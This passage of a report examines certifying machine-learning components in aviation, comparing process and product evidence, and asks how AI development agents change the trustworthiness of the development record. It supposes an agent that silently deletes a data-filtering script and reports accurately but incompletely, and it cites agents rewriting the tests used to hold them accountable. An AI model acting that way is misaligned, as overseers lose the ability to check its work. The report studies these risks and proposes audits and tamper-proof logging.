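# Process evidence and product evidence in certifying machine learning when AI systems do the development

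## What certification asks for: process evidence and product evidence

In certification, someone other than a product's maker formally states in writing that the product meets a set of requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to systems whose failure can kill people or do severe damage, such as aircraft and cars. The certifier of such a system decides whether a particular use of it would expose people to more danger than society accepts. For decades, certifiers have made that decision about ordinary software by relying heavily on evidence that its developers worked in a disciplined way. This practice is poorly suited to machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from data. It is even less suited to cases where AI systems do the development work, because it was based on the discipline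 of human engineers.

A certifier did not build the system and cannot observe everything it will do, so they have to decide using the evidence the applicant provides. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) writes that every form of certification involves scrutinizing an argument in which evidence must justify claims about safety. Some of this evidence is about the product, such as test results and mathematical proofs, and some is about the process of building it, such as the developers' qualifications and the coding standards they followed.

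Process evidence is about how someone made a thing, and product evidence is about the thing itself. For a weld in a steel bridge, process evidence includes the welder's certificate, the written procedure for the joint and the log of the day's work. An X-ray of the finished joint, which can show cracks and pores, is product evidence. Each kind can miss problems that the other helps guard against. A certified welder can make a mistake, and the X-ray may then show a pore that the paperwork does not. But a joint that cooled too fast can be brittle without having any gaps for an X-ray to show. It can still crack in a cold winter, and the inspector's protection against that is the record that the welder preheated the steel.

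### How aviation approves software

Aviation has the most detailed rules for software of any industry, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keep theirs closely aligned. Neither agency approves software separately. Rushby explains that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines because experience has shown that many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

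The work therefore starts with the aircraft. Engineers list its functions, such as braking or fuel management, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, malfunctioned or did something unintended. They grade the consequences by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the rule for aeroplane systems, gives a tolerable rate of failure for each grade. Each grade also has a design assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorously the developers must work. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, lists the levels, from A for the worst consequences to E for none.

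| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | DAL | Target rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | A | about 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | B | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | C | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | D | about 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required |
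| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | E | none |

The pairing is a default. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), engineers also consider the architecture when they assign a level, since a backup or a second channel can reduce the effect of a failure. The rates are also guides to judgement. The FAA treats a calculation that meets the required rate as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough, and it separately forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

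Rushby derives the figure of one in a billion from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about 10⁷ flight hours. He assumes that each aircraft has 10 systems and that each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, making 100 possible failures per aircraft. For the expected number of such failures over the life of the fleet to stay below one, each of the 100 can have a rate of no more than about one in 10⁷ × 100 hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators have kept the 10⁻⁹ figure even though fleets have since grown far beyond 100 aircraft.

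Applicants usually seek approval for the software inside these systems by following DO-178C. The American standards body RTCA publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text under the name ED-12C. The first version appeared in 1982, and a joint committee finished the current one in November 2011. Applicants may propose another method, but they must persuade the regulator that it is equally good.

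DO-178C sets objectives that a developer must meet and describes activities and documents that would meet them. For example, suppose an aircraft-level requirement is that the fuel in the two wings stay in balance. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement that the pump on the heavier side start when the difference between the tanks passes a set amount. A low-level requirement then specifies which sensor values the program compares and how often, and a programmer writes code to satisfy it. Reviewers check each step against the one above it, and testers write tests from the requirements and run them on the executable program.

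The steps must be linked so that every requirement can be traced down to code and every line of code can be traced back up to a requirement. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that downward traceability shows that the team has addressed every requirement, while upward traceability shows that every line of code has a purpose. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is a warning sign, because it might do something that nobody has considered.

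How much of this a team must do depends on the level. In DO-178B, the previous edition, Rushby counts 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. At each of these levels, someone independent of the development team must do some of the checks. Checking that a team has done all this takes many people, and in the United States engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturer do much of the work. They review the project at set stages of development. Rushby notes the obvious worry about a conflict of interest, but also the counterargument that an insider may know the system better than any outside reviewer.

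Delseny and colleagues call such standards process-based, meaning that the applicant provides assurance by completing a prescribed development process. The label is fair but imprecise. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. They wrote it as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given environment. They found objectives about the final software, intermediate products such as requirements documents, and the process itself. With few exceptions, these objectives fit into a main argument that the software correctly does what the aircraft's designers asked of it, or a supporting argument that justifies confidence in the main one. Most of the process objectives belonged to the supporting argument.

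Process evidence carries so much weight because a rate of one failure in a billion hours is far too low for a test programme to demonstrate, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex functions may be impossible or impractical. Applicants may therefore show that they developed the system rigorously instead of measuring its failure rate, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

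Rushby's slides, *Scientific Certification*, put the reasoning bluntly: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He added that there is little evidence about which practices work, or that more of them is better. The rates in the table concern how often a function fails, while the objectives of DO-178C concern whether code matches its requirements, and the standard has no formula for converting one into the other. Matching the requirements also doesn't help when the requirements are wrong. From incident reports and anecdotal evidence, Rushby concluded in 2011 that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. If he is right, the process is very good at getting the code right but weaker at the earlier step of deciding what the code should do.

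### Why a trained model does not trace to requirements

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers assemble examples instead of choosing the weights themselves. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs on those examples are close to the correct ones. Tambon and colleagues describe this as a shift from deduction, where programmers write rules that produce the behaviour, to induction, where training starts from examples of the behaviour and produces something that serves as rules.

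Teams use machine learning where they cannot write the requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera system that finds the runway. No text can list every way a runway may look through every sensor, in all weather and light, so the developers collect images, perhaps millions of them, and hope these will supply what the written requirements leave out. They must then describe the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, and show that the images represent it. If faulty requirements were already the weak point of ordinary flight software, this approach is worrying, because the data set now largely serves as a requirement and nobody can review it line by line.

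The downward links also fail, because no single weight in the runway detector can be matched to a requirement it implements. Each weight has its value because that value, in combination with all the others, lowered the average error over the whole set of images. The small program that runs the model by multiplying and adding can still be traced, but the behaviour is in the weights. Vidot and colleagues conclude that developers can no longer use traceability to demonstrate that the implementation is complete, and that the usual activities cannot rule out unintended behaviour.

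A team could meet one of the Level A objectives for a neural network without achieving what the objective is meant to achieve. The objective calls for tests that exercise the conditions in each of the program's decisions, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements and then measure the coverage on the code. According to Rushby, this serves three purposes. It makes testing thorough, it forces the team to write requirements as detailed as the code's own branching, and it exposes code that no requirement reaches. The code that runs a typical neural network has hardly any branches, so a handful of images could exercise nearly all of it. A team could therefore satisfy the criterion quickly without achieving any of the three purposes. DO-178C does not record these purposes. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no stated reason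 why a given group of objectives should suffice for the conclusion it supports, which makes it hard to say what a substitute objective for machine learning would have to accomplish.

The difficulty depends on the level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning component can meet the objectives of Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. The structure of the standard probably explains much of this. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the Level D argument goes directly from high-level requirements to the executable program, and low-level requirements enter only at Level C. Developers therefore don't have to account for the inside of the model at Level D. They do have to where a failure could injure or kill, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning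 Systems* (2023) finds a gap in the current certification process for those cases.

The main attempts to fill this gap, including EASA's learning assurance and the University of York's AMLAS method, rebuild the chain from documented work on data, training and verification. This makes the development record, the documents and logs from which an outsider can reconstruct what was done and why, more important than it was for ordinary software. A reviewer who doubts a line of code can read it, but the only thing to read about a doubtful weight is the history of how it was produced.

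### Where the two kinds of evidence depend on each other

Certifiers need process evidence, which shows how a model was developed, to interpret its test results. Suppose a runway detector gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 test images. That score is product evidence, but how much certifiers can rely on it depends on where the images came from, whether near-copies of them were in the training data, and what the developers did with the score.

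Choosing a model by its test score can make that score misleading. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of the detector, each of which would be right 95% of the time in service, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions err independently of each other, the best will score close to 96.7%. Even if the team calculates and reports that score honestly, it makes the detector's errors look a third rarer than they are. Developers therefore keep a held-out test set, which they don't use to train models or choose between them. An assessor can't tell from the finished model whether they kept this data separate, and needs the development record to check.

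Rushby makes a more basic version of the same point in his slides. He partly agrees with the common criticism that standards pay too much attention to process, but observes that some process is necessary even to know that the code under review is the version that passed the tests.

Process evidence also depends on product evidence, because a record that nobody can check against what it describes is worth little more than its author's word. If a record states that the team removed all mislabelled images, for example, a reviewer can inspect a sample of the data set.

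For most of the history of certification, process evidence came from engineers who understood what they had built and could answer questions about it. A development agent is an AI system that writes code, prepares data, runs training experiments or selects models with little human direction. It can also write the record of that work. When no human understood the development, what can process evidence still establish about the model, and how far can product evidence replace it?

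## What a machine-learning development record contains and what it shows

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has the most detailed list of what a machine-learning development record should contain. EASA published the second issue of this concept paper in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with one as part of a team. The paper is not binding, and EASA warns that it is not yet definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval while the agency writes formal rules.

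*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) centres on learning assurance, which it describes as all the actions needed to ensure, with enough confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process. It also notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. An applicant therefore has to justify its methods as well as its results.

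EASA draws the machine-learning development process as a W. Ordinary aviation projects follow a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests. A machine-learning team works down from requirements through data to training, then back up to verify the trained model. It then goes down again to convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer, and up again to verify that version. The second check is necessary because conversion can change the model, for example by storing its weights in a different number format.

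### Preparing, splitting and tracing the data

Before collecting data, the team writes data quality requirements. These cover where the data comes from, how people or tools will label it, how accurate it must be and how well it must represent the ODD. Under Objectives DM-03 to DM-05, the applicant then defines and documents every operation that turns raw data into training data. EASA's examples include converting units, filling in missing values and removing outliers.

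These routine steps can do damage that no later test will reveal. Suppose a team preparing images for a runway detector discards the 2% in which the runway is barely visible, because an automatic filter marks them as outliers. If the team filters the images before splitting them into training and test sets, the test set will lack the hard-to-see ones too. The detector then scores well without being tested in poor visibility, and an assessor could learn this only from the record of the filtering step.

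Objective DM-06 specifies three separate data sets. The team trains on the first, uses the second, the validation set, to compare versions and adjust settings, and keeps the third for the final test. For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the other two, though it might accept some overlap where a failure matters little. A test set can meet this rule and still closely resemble the training data. For example, two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are different data points, but a detector trained on one is barely tested by the other. An assessor therefore needs to know which flight each image came from.

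Under DM-07, the team should verify the data throughout. EASA expects applicants to be able to trace each data set through every intermediate version back to its source, and to show that each operation is reproducible. They must also look for wrong labels, sensor errors and gaps in coverage.

EASA suggests looking for gaps by dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision-avoidance network with seven parameters: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time to their closest approach, and the previous advice, which has five possible values. Dividing the other six parameters into ten intervals each gives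 10⁶ × 5, or 5 million, boxes. A million examples would leave at least 4 million of them empty.

EASA asks for less than this for measuring performance. Under LM-16, which concludes the verification of the trained model, tests should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. With the same intervals, the collision-avoidance network has only 1,800 pairwise combinations, and each test case covers 21 of them. But pairwise tests could miss a fault that needs three conditions together, such as a close aircraft at an unusual angle just after a change of advice. For stability under small disturbances, EASA still asks for coverage of the whole ODD, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls the evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle. Completeness is even harder to show for images. EASA accepts that judging it takes extensive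 expert work in most cases, so this part of the record depends on a person who understood the data.

Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from the data automatically. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded condition and counts a new condition as inside the ODD if the combined height of the bumps there exceeds a threshold. The same inputs always produce the same ODD, which makes the step easy to audit. However, DM-08 calls for the applicant to confirm that both the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, and an ODD computed from the data is not an independent check for conditions missing from the data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the method needs an independently specified ODD for comparison.

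### Training records and reasons for choices

Under LM-02, the team sets requirements for training before it begins. These requirements cover the type of model, the learning algorithm, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the initial weights, and the results that will count as acceptable. EASA expects them in the planning documents. Without a dated plan, an assessor can't tell whether the team required 95% accuracy from the start or settled on 95% after the model reached it.

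LM-02 also comes closest to requiring reasons, because the applicant must explain how the loss function relates to the performance that matters in flight. If the runway detector's loss function counts every error equally, training will favor a model that misses one runway over a model that slightly misplaces two, although the miss may be far more dangerous. Most of the other objectives cover what the team did rather than why, so a record could fully satisfy many of them without explaining the team's choices.

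LM-05 calls for the results of training, including curves showing how the error changed during training. If the error keeps falling on the training set but rises on the validation set, the model may be overfitting, meaning that it is learning peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. EASA allows a team to repeat training until the model performs as expected, but LM-05 does not expressly call for the results of abandoned attempts, which would show how much selection lay behind the final model's score.

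Under LM-07-SL (SL means supervised learning, from labelled examples), a team should provide evidence that its training process is reproducible. EASA connects this with the balance between bias and variance. A model family that is too simple misses real patterns (bias), and one that is too flexible gives very different results from slightly different data (variance). A team can estimate both by training repeatedly on different parts of its data. LM-11 extends the idea to the learning algorithm. The team replaces some data points, adds labelling errors or changes the random starting values, then checks whether training still produces a similar model.

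An assessor who has the data, code and settings can check these two objectives, unlike the rest of the record, by running the training again. The result does not depend on the honesty or understanding of whoever wrote the report.

### Which objectives an assessor can check without the record

The remaining objectives concern the trained model. Under LM-09, the team evaluates the model's performance on the test set, and under LM-10 it tests the model against its requirements. LM-12 covers stability under ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise, and LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs outside the ODD and inputs constructed to fool the model. Under LM-14, the team uses the test results to check its generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data.

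The table sorts the objectives by the evidence that an assessor who already has the component's requirements and ODD would need. The record here includes the retained data sets.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Evidence needed | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-03 to DM-05 | Define and document data preparation | Record only | Preparation that removes or distorts hard cases in every data set |
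| DM-06 | Separate training, validation and test sets | Record only | Testing on cases the model has learned from |
| DM-07 | Verify the data and trace it to its sources | Record only | Wrong labels, gaps in coverage, unknown origins |
| LM-02 | Set requirements for training and its results | Record only | Criteria chosen to fit the results; an unsuitable loss function |
| LM-05 | Document the results of training | Record only | Overfitting or erratic training behind a good final score |
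| LM-07-SL | Balance bias and variance; show that training is reproducible | Record only | A good result that came from luck |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Record only | A model that depends on a few examples or one random start |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test set | Both | Poor performance on new cases |
| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bound | Both | A guarantee that fails on new data |
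| LM-10 | Test behaviour against requirements | Finished model | Failure to do the specified job |
| LM-12 | Verify stability across the ODD | Finished model | Large changes in output from small disturbances |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Finished model | Dangerous behaviour in rare or hostile conditions |

Nine of these fourteen objectives depend on the record alone. An assessor who received only the model's weights could fully check just three of the fourteen. The objectives differ in importance, so these counts don't measure the record's share of the safety case.

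EASA's rules for purchased models support this division, although EASA does not sort its objectives this way. An applicant who buys a trained model may rely on the seller's documentation for LM-03 to LM-08 and for LM-11. If the documentation is insufficient, those objectives apply in full. The applicant must perform LM-09, LM-10 and LM-12 to LM-15 on the model itself, unless the seller supplies a version already verified on its target computer.

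The buyer also has to assemble a new test set and verify its quality. This makes LM-09 much less dependent on the seller's record, because the buyer no longer needs to know how the seller divided its data. The buyer still has to rule out that the seller trained on the same images, which is a real risk if both used public collections. Fresh test data can replace some process evidence, provided that someone independent of the developer collects it and documents how they did so.

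EASA also lets an applicant use reverse engineering to produce missing parts of the record when raising a model from DAL D to the more critical DAL C. This could work for a description of the model's structure, which anyone can read from the file, but it can't establish whether developers looked at the test set while choosing between versions. If nobody recorded that at the time, collecting a new test set is the safer remedy.

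### How EASA is revising the objectives

In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which moves the framework towards formal regulation. EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Like Issue 02, it covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second notice in 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations for particular parts of aviation.

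Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it extends the technical scope to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent. The agency took comments until 12 August 2026.

The record remains important in the new draft. Christensen and colleagues match selected objectives from Issue 02 to their counterparts in Issue 03, where the requirements for data verification, reproducibility and stable learning all reappear under new numbers. Reproducibility and stable learning now partly share an objective, which makes sense because the same repeated training runs can provide evidence for both.

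### AMLAS: attaching the record to an argument

A list of objectives doesn't explain why meeting them should make a model safe. Holloway and Graydon found the same omission in DO-178C. The University of York's AMLAS method addresses this omission by having developers build the argument and the evidence together. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues describe the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). Each of the method's six stages produces documents that go into a part of the safety case.

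| Stage | What the team produces | Claim that the stage's argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Safety requirements for the component, from the system's hazards and environment | The component's contribution to system safety is clearly defined |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Meeting them is enough to meet the requirements from stage 1 |
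| 3. Data management | Data requirements, data sets and a log of how the team generated them | The data is good enough for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Model learning | A model, internal test results and a development log | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Model verification | Results from independent tests or formal verification | The model meets its safety requirements |
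| 6. Model deployment | Integration tests and a plan for handling the model's errors | The system remains safe with the model installed |

For the runway detector, stage 1 might begin with the hazard that the aircraft lines up with a taxiway. Stage 2 turns this hazard into a maximum rate of false detections at a given distance. The team then has a reason to collect many taxiway images in stage 3, and a reviewer can ask whether it collected enough. A reviewer can also ask this under EASA's objectives, but AMLAS requires the team to write down the steps that connect the hazard to the images.

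The method also shows what an assessor loses when a document is missing or untrustworthy. A false development log directly damages the stage 4 argument. The stage 5 argument can still hold if a separate team controlled the verification data, which AMLAS says developers should not have access to. However, a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is, and AMLAS relies on reviewers to challenge each claim.

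The original method was for supervised learning. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. Their example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding with anything. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so there is no fixed set of images to inspect. The record has to describe the simulator, the rewards and the situations the learner encountered. An error in the simulator can affect the training and the tests in the same way, much as a bad filter does with images.

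### The industry standard in preparation

Industry is writing its own standard for aviation, to be issued as ARP6983 by the engineering society SAE International and as ED-324 by EUROCAE. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

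SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) introduces the machine-learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. Existing standards still apply to the aircraft, the system and the ordinary software around the constituent, so the new standard only has to cover what they leave out. Like EASA's framework, the draft presented to the FAA in 2025 focuses on learning assurance.

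The committee's first issue covers only supervised learning done before deployment, so the model cannot change in service. It goes no higher than DAL C, which means an applicant cannot use it where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. As in DO-178C, the number of objectives and documents depends on the effect of a failure. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a second issue.

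The draft covers performance as well as process. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, because safety in machine learning depends on reaching thresholds and accepting some error. A team must therefore state how often the model may be wrong and show that it stays within that limit. The cap at DAL C limits how much this proves, and the committee describes the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It has not claimed that good learning records and test scores would be enough for a function whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

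### Does a good process produce a good product?

All of these frameworks assume that a disciplined process makes a safe product more likely. The best evidence for this is the record of software developed under DO-178. Rushby found that no failures came from programming errors, which is impressive because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year with such software in their flight controls, engines and displays.

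There are good reasons to think the process contributed. Reviews can catch a mistake before it reaches the code, and to base tests on requirements, engineers have to write down what the software should do in unusual cases. The amount of work may also discourage careless companies from entering the market. Rushby has argued that standards of this kind suit fields that change slowly, because each new edition can include the lessons of earlier failures. They are less suitable when the problems or methods are new.

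But the good record has other possible causes. Aircraft have backup systems, trained crews and independent accident investigators, and manufacturers usually modify designs that have already flown for years. Nobody has built comparable fleets with and without DO-178, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of these other factors. A wider study by the US National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007), found too little data on software failures and on how well different development methods work. It recommended that developers make explicit claims about their software and support them with evidence. It still called for a rigorous process, partly because the evidence would be unreliable without one.

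Accidents show where the inference fails. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 operated by Qantas pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a faulty unit had sent false spikes in the data for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control software ignored a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but it could accept a second spike that arrived at the end of that interval. The programmers had correctly implemented the algorithm, but its designers had not foreseen this pattern.

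The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software did what Boeing had specified, but the specified behaviour was unsafe.

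According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), Boeing had graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it. Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator without a false sensor reading, which would also have set off several distracting alarms. A function whose failure is graded major needs only DAL C, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic effects. More rigorous coding would not have helped, because the error was in the hazard assessment that set how much rigour the function needed.

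A defender of process evidence can reply, probably correctly, that engineers failed to follow the process properly at the aircraft level and that a better assessment would have caught the problem. But an assessor who read only the software record would have found nothing wrong. Machine learning makes this kind of error harder to see. The MCAS requirement was at least a written statement that a sceptical engineer could question, whereas much of the requirement for a runway detector is in its image data. A team can prepare, split and trace that data perfectly without noticing that it leaves out a dangerous condition.

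The good record of DO-178 software also can't simply carry over to learning assurance. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems, so no fleet has a history that could show whether EASA's objectives work. Rushby's point about slow-changing fields counts against those objectives too, because both the products and the methods are new.

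Some parts of the record have better support than this, because they do not depend on a general link between discipline and safety. For instance, a trustworthy record of how the team split the data rules out the possibility that a good score came from training on the test images. Most of the record-only objectives in the table likewise rule out an error that developers already understand. They would serve the same purpose whether a person or a development agent did the work, as long as the assessor can establish that the record is true.

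## What happens to the record when AI systems do the development

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to develop a runway detector. She gives it two million images, a required detection rate and a week of computing time. The agent cleans the images, writes the training code and runs 10,000 experiments. In each one it changes something, such as the loss function or the structure of the model, and uses the result to decide what to try next. At the end of the week it delivers one model and a fluent twenty-page report on how it arrived at the design. The engineer finds the report sensible and submits it with the model for approval.

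An assessor who relies on a report of an AI agent's development work may lack a usable record for three reasons. The agent may have taken steps that nobody recorded, the logs may be complete but too long for anyone to read, or the reasons given in the report may not be what caused the agent's choices. Better logging can capture steps that would otherwise be missing, but it makes the logs longer and does little to show whether the stated reasons are true.

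### How much of the work agents already do

AI companies report that their own development is already moving towards this example. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

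In an Anthropic research project closer to the runway example, a group of Claude agents worked on the open problem of how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A runway detector could likewise score well on the measure the engineer supplied and less well on an aircraft.

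*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a later figure from Anthropic, which in August 2026 rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin et al. point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

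All of these figures are self-reports. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The other main source is benchmarks, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these may not reflect how far real development has been automated.

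One of the trials in safety-critical industries gave the AI a much smaller role. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a two-week pilot at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, where nine developers used a coding assistant on production projects. The assistant could write a function, edit one, or check code against a set of rules. Developers could run the check themselves on any code, because the designers thought a model was badly placed to judge whether its own output needed scrutiny. Checking got four votes as the most-used tool, while writing and editing got three each. The evidence comes from a survey, and the researchers did not record whether developers committed the generated code to the product. The pilot therefore shows how a cautious company might use an assistant, but not how a component built by agents would fare in certification.

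### Steps that nobody records

Early in its week, the agent in the runway example writes a short script to remove corrupted images. The script discards any image in which it cannot find the edges of the runway, including most of those taken in haze. The agent saves the remaining images, uses them for every later experiment, and deletes the script along with its other temporary files. Its final report describes the data as cleaned of corrupted images. This is true, but an assessor who reads it has no way to learn that most of the haze images were also removed.

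Human teams forget to write things down too, but an assessor can find and question the engineer who wrote the script. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, argues that institutions have spent centuries building ways to hold people to account for delegated work. Someone who signs off a change can answer questions and face sanctions, and often says when they are unsure. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation assigns responsibility to a person. Current systems also write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

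It may also be impossible to ask the agent why it made its choices. They depended on its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the output of its tools, and much of this can disappear when the run ends. The engineer could start the same AI model again and ask why the haze images are gone, but without the original context the model could only guess from the remaining files, as the assessor could.

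Supporters of automated development make a strong case in reply that the record of an agent's work could be better than that of a human team's. An agent works entirely through software, so its operator can record every command, file, random seed and result as it happens. Few human teams keep notes that complete. The log would even include the 9,999 abandoned experiments, whose results EASA does not expressly ask for. An assessor could also rerun the recorded commands and check that they produce the same model, or nearly the same one, since parallel computing can introduce small numerical differences.

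The log has to come from a system the agent cannot change. Dykstra notes that agents may alter the artefacts that others use to hold them accountable, for example by rewriting tests along with the code. He proposes that an agent that makes a change should not also control the logging settings, the approval policy or the standard its tests apply.

Replay also repeats only the agent's commands, not its decisions, and better logging can't change that. If the engineer reran the agent itself, it might choose differently, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version by then. A successful replay shows that the recorded steps lead to the delivered model, but not that the steps were good, because it also repeats any mistakes in the log, such as running the script that removed the haze.

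### Logs that nobody has time to read

The agent produced the logs of 10,000 experiments in one week. At five minutes per experiment, reading them would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

Ordinary software companies already face a mild form of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

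| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company kept up mostly by handing review to software. Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests received only a human approval without comment, so the human reviews that disappeared were largely those with comments.

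Review is also sparse in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Some maintainers probably read changes without leaving a comment, but an assessor who depends on the record cannot count those reviews.

Less review has not obviously made the software worse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely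 as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

These results count against the idea that AI-written code is inherently careless, but they are weak evidence about code for an aircraft. The agents in the Python projects mostly did repetitive, well-structured tasks, and the comparison covered only changes that maintainers had already accepted. The measures also miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems, as He and colleagues say. A business can fix a bug when a customer complains, but an error in a runway detector may appear only in rare weather, so a few months of ordinary use would reveal little about it.

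#### Sampling the log

An assessor can read a random sample of the logs instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the logs contain a fault, the chance of finding at least one faulty log in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bodkin and his co-authors use this formula to plan audits of AI research. When 5% of items are faulty, 90 random checks give a 99% chance of finding a fault, provided the assessor can recognise it.

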